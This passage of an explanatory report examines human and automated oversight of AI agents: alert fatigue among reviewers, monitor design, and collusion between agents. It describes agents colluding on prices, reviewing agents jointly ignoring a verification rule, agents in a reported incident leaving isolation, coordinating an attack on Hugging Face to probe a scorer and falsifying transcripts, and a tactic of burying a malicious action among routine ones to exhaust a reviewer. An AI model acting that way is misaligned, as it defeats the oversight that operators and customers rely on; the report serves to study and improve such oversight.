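Rath chose the weights and the 0.75 threshold by hand, and they can miss large changes. If response consistency fell from 1 to 0.2 and the other groups stayed at 1, the score would be 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.70 = 0.76, and there would be no alarm. A fall in any single measure can't trigger an alarm if the score starts at 1, because no measure counts for more than a tenth of the total. If people suddenly had to intervene in every case at the service desk, the score would fall by less than 0.07 unless other measures fell as well.

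The rule of three windows in a row may also be weaker than it sounds. If the window moves forward one interaction at a time, three successive windows share 48 of their 50 interactions, so the second and third add very little new evidence.

The paper reports that, in 847 simulated workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not measurements of deployed agents. Readers could easily miss this because the paper's list of limitations refers to data from financial services and to observation windows of up to 18 months, which suggests that the study observed real systems.

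The twelve measures are still worth recording, and charting them separately would keep one bad result from being averaged away. But separate charts produce more false alarms in total. If the manager kept twelve charts for each of her twenty agents, and each chart raised a false alarm once every 13 years on average, she would get about 18 false alarms a year.

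## How reviewers stop reading alerts, and how to measure it

Eighteen false alarms a year would be too few to tire a reviewer, but alerts about individual decisions are much more frequent. The manager who received forty a day was clearing each one in a few seconds by her sixth week. Several things could explain this, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Why attention declines

She may have become habituated, meaning that after hundreds of harmless alerts she dismisses new ones automatically, before reading them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes this habit among hospital clinicians, who then overlook real warnings along with the false ones. Habituation is specific to a familiar kind of alert, so a night's sleep may not reverse it, but she might still notice an alert that looks different.

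Or she may have come to trust the agents. If the retention agent's last two hundred requests were all sound, she could reasonably decide that the next one isn't worth two minutes. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described checking less after repeated successes. She may then also accept the rare request that is wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites earlier research in which even experts followed incorrect advice from automated aids, and training did not prevent it.

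Exhaustion builds up over a day and eases with rest. An exhausted manager still intends to read the alert, but she can no longer remember five earlier payments at once.

Loss of skill takes months or years. The closest measurement that Gan and Gan report comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous). After clinics introduced AI to help find them, the detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the patients may explain part of the fall.

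A better monitor can make this problem worse. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation with an excellent automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the staff are out of practice. With a poorer checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes further and argues that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight needs. It is a position paper that draws on decades of automation research but adds no new experiment.

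### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have recorded how people respond to alerts for many years. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, and the doctor can accept the warning or override it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 6,551 of 7,098 warnings about drug combinations in 2020, or 92.2%.

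In about 60% of overrides, the doctors said they would follow the warning's advice in another way. These were the two most common reasons they gave: they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). The 92% override rate is therefore not the share of warnings they ignored. Doctors may have clicked some of these reasons out of habit, but the override rate doesn't measure how often that happened.

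In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who received 326,203 drug alerts and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, over three and a half years. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

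Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate among clinicians (for example, 14% instead of 20%). Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients and visits made no measurable difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not show the decline over time that habituation would predict, but Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to a new alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

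These results suggest that receiving too many alerts at once, and too many repeats, lowers acceptance more than a busy schedule does. But the study compared different clinicians, so it can't show that the same clinician would accept a larger share of alerts if she received fewer. It also measured whether clinicians accepted alerts, not whether they should have, because nobody could judge more than a million alerts. Dismissing an alert doesn't prove inattention, since a clinician may be paying full attention when she dismisses the fourth copy of a reminder.

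### Security analysts

*Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that security analysts also have to examine hundreds or thousands of harmless alerts, because often more than 95% of the alerts from systems that watch computer networks for attacks are false alarms. It also reports that researchers have published few quantitative experiments on analysts' performance, partly because the work is sensitive and analysts are hard to recruit. As a result, the volume of alerts is much better documented than the number of attacks that analysts miss because of it.

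### Permission requests from agents

The largest published test of people who approve agents' actions comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. Its programming agent, Claude Code, used to request users' approval by default before running most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests and presents an experiment to justify replacing most of them with an automated check.

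A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue would produce that decline. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) had proposed testing whether developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, and the decline supports that hypothesis. However, Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command at each stage, or whether its position was random. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why five in six testers missed the command near the start. They may already have been in the habit of approving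 requests without reading them closely, or not cared much about code that wasn't theirs.

The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers had refused 6 of the 116 it allowed. If people this inattentive had reviewed everything the check allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned them off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and classed user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

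Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds spent a simulated day with an assistant that attempted 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. People who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In a second group, a model allowed eight necessary actions and asked about the other ten, including all seven excessive ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, even though they made up a much larger share of its requests. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

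A third group wrote rules in advance and received about 11 requests each, but it blocked only about 40%. Some of its members joined later and were not randomly assigned. Eighteen requests in about eleven minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so the study is weak evidence about fatigue. Also, some of the approved actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on overseeing AI consists of conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial tasks. Both of these experiments used artificial tasks, and neither followed a reviewer through weeks of real work.

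### What a tiring reviewer does to a monitor

Suppose a service desk makes 10,000 decisions in a day, 10 of them harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful decisions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It sends 9 real alerts and 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200 false ones, or 209 in total. About 96% of the alerts are false, which is similar to the share that network analysts see.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who can't keep up with such a queue. Her reliability at the alert in position ℓ is

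*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is her capacity, the number of alerts she can review before her attention declines. Reliability is the chance that she stops a harmful decision when its alert reaches her. With a capacity of 50, she stops every harmful decision among the first 50 alerts, but her reliability falls to 80% at the 60th alert and 20% from the 90th onwards.

If the 9 real alerts are scattered at random through the queue, the share she stops is her average reliability over all 209 positions. Her reliability sums to 50 over the first 50 positions, 23.6 over the next 40, and 23.8 over the last 119. The average is 97.4/209, or 47%, so she stops about 4 of the 9.

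A stricter monitor might catch only 70% of harmful decisions but have a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It sends 7 real alerts and about 50 false ones. The reviewer is 99% reliable on average over these 57 alerts, and she stops nearly all 7 of the harmful decisions it caught.

| | Looser monitor | Stricter monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total alerts | 209 | 57 |
| Real alerts | 9 | 7 |
| Harmful decisions that a tireless reviewer stops | 9 | 7 |
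| Harmful decisions that Turan's reviewer stops | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Harmful decisions stopped at the Anthropic testers' rates | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The last row assumes that a reviewer stops 17% of harmful decisions in the first 50 alerts and 5% after that. The stricter monitor still does better, but in both cases the reviewer contributes very little. If she could read more than about 130 alerts before tiring, the looser monitor would be better.

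Turan applied the model to 125 possible actions by coding agents, which a language model and a set of rules had scored for risk, to find what share of them to send to the reviewer. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best share was 72%, which let 22% of dangerous actions through, while sending everything let 39% through. For a reviewer with a capacity of 10, the best share was 64%, which let 56% through, while sending everything let 69% through. These failure rates are high partly because Turan chose difficult cases and counted 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, whereas only one decision in a thousand at the service desk is harmful.

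In the same model, an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action behind many routine ones. If 88% of routine actions go to the reviewer, 50 routine actions place the malicious one about 45th in her queue. With a capacity of 25 alerts, she misses it 40% of the time. If only 26% of routine actions reach her, the attacker needs about 100 routine actions before she starts to miss anything.

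Turan warns that all of this follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real people. If reliability falls enough with each alert, sending more alerts must eventually do harm, so the simulation isn't evidence that extra alerts do harm in practice. The model also starts with a perfect reviewer, while the Anthropic testers were poor from the start. Their decline from 17% to 5% gives a rough idea of what a measured curve might look like, but two points aren't enough to tell whether attention falls steadily or drops suddenly after some number of alerts.

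### Should a person approve every consequential act?

Counting stopped decisions favours the stricter monitor, but it gives a $15 credit the same weight as a deleted customer database. The stricter monitor never shows a person 3 of the 10 harmful decisions, and any of the three could be the deletion. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that controls should be strongest where the stakes are high or nobody can undo the action. A monitor may also miss every case of a kind of fraud that its designers hadn't thought of, while an attentive person might notice it.

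But a person who approves without reading provides none of this protection, and her approval may do further harm. Agents that look up past decisions can treat it as a precedent, as described earlier in the discussion of drift. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar risk in training. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, a model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without thinking.

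The two positions conflict much less if consequential acts are rare. Suppose only 20 of the day's 10,000 decisions could do serious, irreversible damage, and one of the 10 harmful decisions is among them. The manager reviews all 20 first, then the stricter monitor's 56 or so alerts about everything else. In Turan's model, she stops about 6.5 harmful decisions in total instead of 6.9, but she always stops the serious one, which the monitor alone would have missed 30% of the time.

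This works only while the list stays short. If managers add to it after each incident until it has 200 items, the reviewer will be as tired as she was under the looser monitor. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests sorting actions into those that go ahead automatically, those that need approval and those that are never allowed. It also suggests making mistakes reversible, which would shorten the list of actions a person must catch beforehand.

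### Which records show fatigue

A single approval isn't enough to identify fatigue, even if the log includes reading times, because an expert may also clear a sound request in four seconds, and a wrong approval could be an ordinary mistake. The manager's company has to compare many reviews over time, and every measure that might show fatigue can also change for other reasons.

The approval rate is the easiest measure to collect and probably the least informative. With the looser monitor, a perfect reviewer approves 200 of 209 requests, or 95.7%. If the manager went from reviewing perfectly to approving everything unread, her approval rate would rise by only 4.3 points. It would rise by the same amount if the agents stopped making harmful requests. Anthropic's figure of 97% is therefore consistent with careful review, depending on how many of the requests were bad. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026)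 adds that repeated approvals may reflect pressure to deliver work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends a more useful measure, which compares how often the reviewer overrides a machine with how often independent checks find the machine wrong. For example, if the machine is wrong in 4% of cases and she never overrides it, she isn't reviewing its decisions.

Reading time should fall as attention declines, but it also falls with practice or a clearer display. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approval displays, volunteers took a median of 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 38.6 seconds with the full log. With a display that linked each request to its history, they took 33.2 seconds and approved the fewest unsafe requests. A company that switched from the log to the linked display would therefore see reading times fall even if its reviewers were no more fatigued. Mitchell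 and colleagues suggest checking whether difficult cases still take longer than easy ones. Counting approvals made faster than anyone could read the alert would also help, because an average can hide them if a reviewer sometimes leaves an alert open during a phone call.

Another measure is how often the reviewer asks for more information when the stakes are high. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking this because a reviewer who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. But she may also ask less because the alerts now contain what she needs, or because she gave up asking when answers took an hour to arrive.

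Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they catch errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people supervising a coding agent, in which participants were confident while missing defects that produced no visible error.

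If reviewers can turn alerts off, the log should record when they do. Otherwise, the most fatigued reviewers will drop out of all of these series.

### Planted test cases

The most direct measure is the share of planted test cases that the reviewer catches. A company puts requests with known right answers at random positions in the reviewer's queue, in the same format as the others, and makes sure approving one has no real effect. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) applies this idea to security operations centres by planting synthetic attacks among the alerts, so a centre can test whether a change in its settings affects what analysts report.

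Planted cases need random positions in the queue because alerts late in the day may differ from those in the morning. Suppose the manager catches 90% of planted cases early in the queue and 70% late in it. Under the same conventions as the earlier drift calculations, detecting that drop takes about 50 planted cases at each end of the queue. With one early and one late case a day, the test takes ten working weeks.

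Different comparisons could help identify the cause.

| Compare her catch rate for | A difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Cases early and late in the same day's queue | Exhaustion |
| Familiar and unfamiliar kinds of alert at similar positions | Habituation |
| Cases with the agent's recommendation shown and hidden | Too much trust in the recommendation |
| Comparable cases reviewed alone with plenty of time, this year and last | Loss of skill |

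All of these comparisons can be confounded. For example, habituation can also develop within a single day, and unfamiliar alerts may be harder to review. Small losses of skill are especially hard to measure. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could detect a large shortfall but not the gradual loss between one test and the next.

The planted cases should include sound requests that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the displays with fewer unsafe approvals also had slightly fewer legitimate ones, down from 91.7% with the ordinary prompt to 85.8% with the linked display. Gan and Gan point out that planted errors only measure how well reviewers detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant. If reviewers learn to recognise the tests, the results will be too optimistic.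 Planting many cases also raises the share of alerts that are real, which could itself make reviewers more attentive.

Such tests are also workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that companies could reuse the data to judge employees' performance, and that people may work to improve a measure without doing the job better. They suggest responding to missed cases with a break, a change of task or retraining.

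Planted flaws may be most useful for testing the people who review AI companies' own agents after automated monitors have checked them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes doing this with flaws such as code containing a backdoor, and reports that nobody has published a comparable test of those reviewers. Anthropic's experiment also planted dangerous commands, but its participants were hired testers and no monitor had filtered the requests first.

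### Remedies and their evidence

Removing repeated and trivial alerts has the best support. Besides Ancker and colleagues' results on repeats, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre that averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the centre redesigned the system and cut the volume by 75%, clinicians accepted a larger share of the remaining alerts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the centre removed only insignificant alerts, the significant share would have risen from 8% to 32%, and the acceptance rate would have gone up even if clinicians paid no more attention than before.

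Ranking keeps the looser monitor's alerts but shows the most suspicious first. If ranking puts 7 of its 9 real alerts among the first 50 and leaves the other 2 scattered further down, Turan's reviewer stops about 7.6 harmful decisions, more than with either monitor's alerts in random order. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that hospitals have sorted alerts into tiers and suppressed some, but the studies showed only that this was feasible at single sites. If a monitor underrates a new kind of harm, ranking will put those alerts at the bottom of the queue every day. Moving a few randomly chosen low-ranked alerts to the top would give the manager a chance to notice the error.

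Mitchell and colleagues recommend batching, which means showing a finished piece of work as a whole so that a reviewer can judge related actions together. It might have helped with the service desk's five payments, which looked wrong only as a set. But Mitchell and colleagues cite no trial of whether batching helps people catch more of agents' mistakes, and Ancker and colleagues' finding about reminders per visit is a reason for caution. Reviewers could easily give less attention to twenty requests with a single "approve all" button than to twenty separate ones.

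In the model, four reviewers who rotate and share the 209 alerts stop almost all of the 9 harmful decisions. It is less clear whether a break restores attention to agents' requests. The Anthropic testers' decline within a session suggests that it might, but Ancker and colleagues found that workload made no difference, which suggests that rest won't help if the same pointless alerts are waiting afterwards.

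Rotating people back into the underlying work could help preserve their skill. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. US nuclear regulators already require licensed reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in that role every quarter to keep their active status. At the service desk, the manager could likewise handle some customer complaints herself, without seeing what an agent would have done.

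Plan-level review replaces dozens of small permission requests with one decision about the agent's plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, so they are at least responding to the plans. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they notice dangerous ones. Developers also tend to treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. Each later action therefore needs to be checked against the approved plan. Software could do this and send the manager a new request only when the agent departs from the plan.

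## How agents come to collude over repeated decisions

Two agents that review each other's work every day build up a shared history, and each may learn from it that leniency is rewarded. Pricing agents that watch each other's prices can learn something similar, and so can the finance and retention agents in the earlier example, where one approved generously and the other didn't report complaints. A company may create this risk if it decides to have agents check each other's work because its human reviewers are tired and software doesn't get bored.

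### Why restraint can pay

Suppose two online sellers stock the same kettle, which costs each of them $10. They price in whole dollars, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices match. If both charge $16, each sells 50 kettles and earns $300 a day. If one cuts its price to $15, it sells all 100 and earns $500, while the other earns nothing. Undercutting is therefore more profitable on any single day. Since both sellers can work this out, the price should fall to about $11, where each earns $50 and a further cut would leave no profit.

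Sellers that meet every day also have to think about tomorrow. If the rival answers a price cut by going down to $11 and staying there, the undercutter gains $200 once and loses $250 on every later day. Let *δ* be the weight a seller gives to the next day's profit compared with today's. Then the two courses are worth:

Restraint: 300 + 300*δ* + 300*δ*² + … = 300 / (1 − *δ*)

Undercutting: 500 + 50*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

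Keeping the price unchanged is worth more to a seller than undercutting whenever *δ* is above 4/9, or about 0.44, so a seller that values tomorrow's profit even half as much as today's should not undercut. Neither seller has to propose this to the other. Together, their customers pay $500 a day more than they would at a price of $11.

The arrangement is easier to sustain when rivals respond quickly. If the rival took a week to notice the cut, the undercutter would gain $1,400 first, and the rival would have to keep its price low for six days to cancel that out. Agents that read each other's prices every few minutes leave almost no time to profit from a cut. Restraint is harder to maintain with more sellers. With five sellers at $16, each earns $120 a day, so an undercutter gains $380 and then loses only $100 a day. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites a study by Keppo and colleagues in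 which adding sellers reduced collusion between language models, though not steadily.

All of this requires memory, because a seller that can't recall past prices can't retaliate. Agents usually have this memory in their context or stored notes.

### Learned restraint without messages

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that quite simple programs can discover this kind of restraint by trial and error. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each price it could set, given the prices in the previous round. After each round, it corrects one entry in the table:

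*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s* stands for the last round's prices, *a* for the price the program chose, and *π* for the profit it made. The new prices are *s*′, the "max" picks the best next price *a*′, and *α* sets how far one round can move the estimate. Because the formula counts what the program can earn next, the entry for undercutting falls if low prices tend to follow. In the kettle market, with *δ* = 0.95 and a rival that retaliates forever, the entry for $16 would settle at $6,000 and the entry for $15 at $1,450.

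The programs never exchanged a message, but they learned to charge more than competing sellers would. When the researchers forced one of them to cut its price, the other responded with low prices, and then both gradually raised their prices again. This is good evidence that retaliation kept prices high.

It is less clear how far these results apply to real markets. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Cahyono cites later work in which their collusion broke down when a new rival arrived, because each program had fitted its strategy to the one it trained with. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that some apparent collusion arises because the programs haven't tried enough alternatives.

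Language models need far fewer rounds to collude, presumably because their training data already covers price wars. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game for groups of three to eight Claude agents. All had the same wholesale cost, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. Even when they could not message each other, they matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

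Anthropic calls this collusion, but matching prices are weak evidence by themselves. Two kettle sellers in full competition would also charge the same price, $11. The case for collusion depends on how far the matched prices were above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report. It also doesn't say how many times it ran the game.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give clearer numbers, from a market in which two firms choose how much of each of several products to sell (a Cournot market). The more of a product the firms sell in total, the lower its price, so a firm can keep prices up by selling less.

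Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it. Suppose there are two products, each unit costs $10 to make, and each product's price is $40 minus the number of units sold. If both firms compete in both products, each firm sells 10 units of each product at $20 and earns $200 in total. If each keeps to one product, it sells 15 units at $25 and earns $225. Either firm could earn about $56 extra in one round by also selling the other's product, but if that brought back full competition, it would earn $25 less in every later round.

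Lin and colleagues (2024) found that firms run by language models with lasting memory divide markets without exchanging messages. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six pairings of models, three of which combined different models. They graded collusion by how far each firm specialised and how concentrated sales became.

| Condition (90 runs each) | Result |
|---|---|
| No rule against collusion | Severe collusion in 50% of runs |
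| A written ban in the agents' instructions | No reliable improvement |
| Published rules, with penalties that outside software applies | Severe collusion in 5.6% of runs |

These results fit the repeated-game explanation, because a penalty changes what a firm earns by dividing the market and a ban in the prompt doesn't. But the agents could also read the published rules and the record of enforcement, so the penalties may have worked partly as a more persuasive warning than the ban.

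### Open agreement in messages

Agents that can talk to each other can agree on a price instead of finding one by trial and error. In the kettle market, the threat of retaliation could sustain a price of either $14 or $16, and sellers that can't communicate might take a long time to settle on one. When Anthropic gave its pricing agents a private channel, one of them wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

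*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes similar behaviour in a simulated auction. The sellers had an optional chat channel, and nobody told them to collude. Models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to fix prices. In one message, a seller proposed that everyone ask for 63 in the next round and not undercut each other.

*Colosseum* (2026), which describes a method for auditing groups of agents, argues that an auditor needs evidence of a collusive action, since agents may discuss collusion without going through with it. Agents could also hide a real agreement in innocent-looking text, which *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* treats as a separate strategy.

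### Agents that reason alike

Two copies of one model, given the same instructions and figures, may choose the same price without responding to each other. A kettle seller that expects its rival to make the same choice might compare only two outcomes, $300 a day if both charge $16 and $50 if both charge $11. It would then choose $16, and could do so on the first day, before either seller could retaliate.

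This may be why Cahyono had to abandon two trial experiments with markets. He wanted to see whether agents with a history of collusion would go back to competing, but agents with no history didn't reliably compete either. If prices are high from the first round, repetition can't have caused them.

Anthropic's other experiments show that copies of a model can make very similar choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them named their version of the code "mvp-game-loop". When another group was asked to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

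But agents that act alike don't always cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, as in the kettle market, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. Anthropic's agents played it repeatedly and could talk to each other, yet they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which left them all worse off. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue flooded it with requests, and in one run the queue accepted 117 out of 2.4 million. In both cases, the agents mainly hurt themselves. Similar agents are more likely to act together, but whether this hurts their customers or the agents themselves depends on the situation.

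Using models from different suppliers may reduce collusion. Cahyono cites a study in which models of the same family converged on the same choice more often than other models did when they couldn't communicate. However, Keppo and colleagues found that collusion persisted between language models of different sizes, though not between language models and Q-learning programs.

### Agents that check each other's work

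Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, studied agents in the same position as the service desk's reviewers. The agents worked in pairs through ten rounds of tasks, testing Python code, querying databases or extracting data. After each task, the two agents exchanged messages, and each then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rule required an agent to reject the work unless it had read its partner's complete log.

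No agent could meet that condition. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but an agent could send at most 1,000 characters per round, in messages of up to 200 characters each, according to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, an article about the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. An agent that followed the rule therefore had to reject everything.

The scoring, however, favored breaking the rule. According to Cahyono, a verdict earned 10 points if it correctly reflected whether the partner had done the task properly. The agents did between 85% and 94% of their tasks properly. At 90%, an agent that always accepts would average 9 points per verdict, while one that always follows the rule would average 1.

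The researchers counted a round as collusive when both agents accepted. Across ten models, 94% of sequences had at least one collusive round, a figure Cahyono also gives. Joint acceptance became the normal practice in 79% of sequences, and 66% of all rounds were collusive.

Rzeczpospolita describes three ways in which it began, with a figure for one model in each case.

| How joint acceptance began | Model | Share for that model |
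|---|---|---:|
| The agents openly agreed to accept | Gemini-3.7-Flash | 90% |
| One accepted and earned the reward, and the other followed | GPT-5.6-Luna | 62.5% |
| Both decided separately to ignore the rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% |

These figures come from three different models, so they can't be combined into an overall split. Cahyono, who reused the same environment with newer or smaller models, distinguishes only between open agreement and private relaxation of the rule. Of the 45 colluding pairs he analysed, 9 began with an open agreement. None of the 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs did. His agents may have had less room to negotiate, because they had two rounds of messages per task and Shi and colleagues allowed five.

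Repetition works differently here than in the kettle market. An agent that accepts earns more on average whatever its partner does, so neither agent is tempted to break the arrangement or needs to threaten retaliation. The repeated tasks instead give the agents experience. Liu (2026) reports in *PROVE* that collusion is absent at the start and builds up from one task to the next, and attributes this to accurate feedback accumulating in the agents' memory. Each time the partner's work was right, an agent that had followed the rule learned that its verdict was wrong. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, erasing the agents' memory eliminated the collusion.

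How quickly this happens depends on the model. Among the pairs that Cahyono analysed, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made about two rejections on average before the first joint acceptance, GPT-6-Luna between five and six, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite about eight. A company that tested two reviewing agents on a single task would therefore probably see them follow the rule.

The harm is less obvious than in a price-fixing case, because most of the accepted work was correct. But the company set up the review to catch the other 6% to 15%. Once both agents accept each other's work without the log, each relies on a summary from the agent that may have made the mistake.

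### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of agents coordinated outside any experiment on collusion. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software and launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. Many found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared system. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

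The agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received a task that was unintentionally impossible. An honest attempt would fail, so they shared an interest in fooling the automated scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

This was open agreement on a large scale, with more than 50 agents using the message board within a few hours of the first message. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others passed its assignments on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed shared conventions, using words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with each other's work.

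The kettle example doesn't fully explain this behaviour. Those sellers hold back because each of them profits from it, but some of these agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. They may have reasoned alike and so treated the group's success as their own, but the investigation didn't test that. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises a related concern, that misbehaviour may be correlated across copies of a model, so conditions that mislead one agent mislead many at once.

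Wijk and colleagues, who study AI risks at METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI has published its own account, which the investigators did not verify. The totals are therefore approximate, but the messages leave little doubt that the agents coordinated.

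### Do the experiments produce their own results?

A sceptic could object that most of these studies reward agents for colluding, so it is unsurprising that they collude. The auction sellers' only goal was to maximise profit. Shi and colleagues' agents lost points whenever they followed the rule and their partner was right, and the rule was impossible to satisfy. Cahyono partly accepts this criticism, calling the start of collusion in that game a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule. "Collusion" may also be the wrong word when each agent would gain from breaking the rule on its own.

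Cahyono ran 45 pairs for ten tasks each under the same impossible rule but without any reward, and no pair accepted jointly. The impossible rule alone is therefore not enough to produce collusion. This supports the sceptic's view that the reward is to blame, but it also points to a cause that companies can look for in their own scoring.

The agents weren't just trying to earn points, though, because collusion by Gemini-3.7-Flash fell from 72% to zero when Shi and colleagues rewarded agents for accepting work whether or not it was right. Rzeczpospolita suggests that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as judging the work correctly. That is plausible, but the figure is for a single model. Liu instead trained a model with rewards for verdicts based on proper evidence. Its collusion rate in new sequences fell from 65% to 1%, and it did its own tasks about as well as before.

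The agents in the auction may not have known they were doing anything wrong, but Shi and colleagues' agents had been given the rule. One Qwen model wrote that its instructions required it to reject, then treated them as only a guideline. In the Cournot market, an explicit ban made no reliable difference.

None of this shows how often working agents collude. Suppose 94% of reviewing pairs collude when an honest verdict lowers their scores, and none do otherwise. If one company in fifty scores its agents that way, the overall rate is about 2%. Cahyono also cites work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) in which harmless-looking phrases in the instructions changed how much pricing agents colluded. Real markets may also include sellers that refuse to collude, and in another study he cites, one such participant was enough to break up the collusion.

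The Hugging Face incident is less open to the objection of artificiality than any of the experiments, because nobody deliberately put honest agents at a disadvantage. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks by accident, and a company that sets a careless target could make the same mistake. But the incident doesn't show how often agents collude either. The 1,200 agents on the message board were at most about 6% of those launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Most of the others may never have found the board, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused to join.

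## Detecting collusion in a history of decisions

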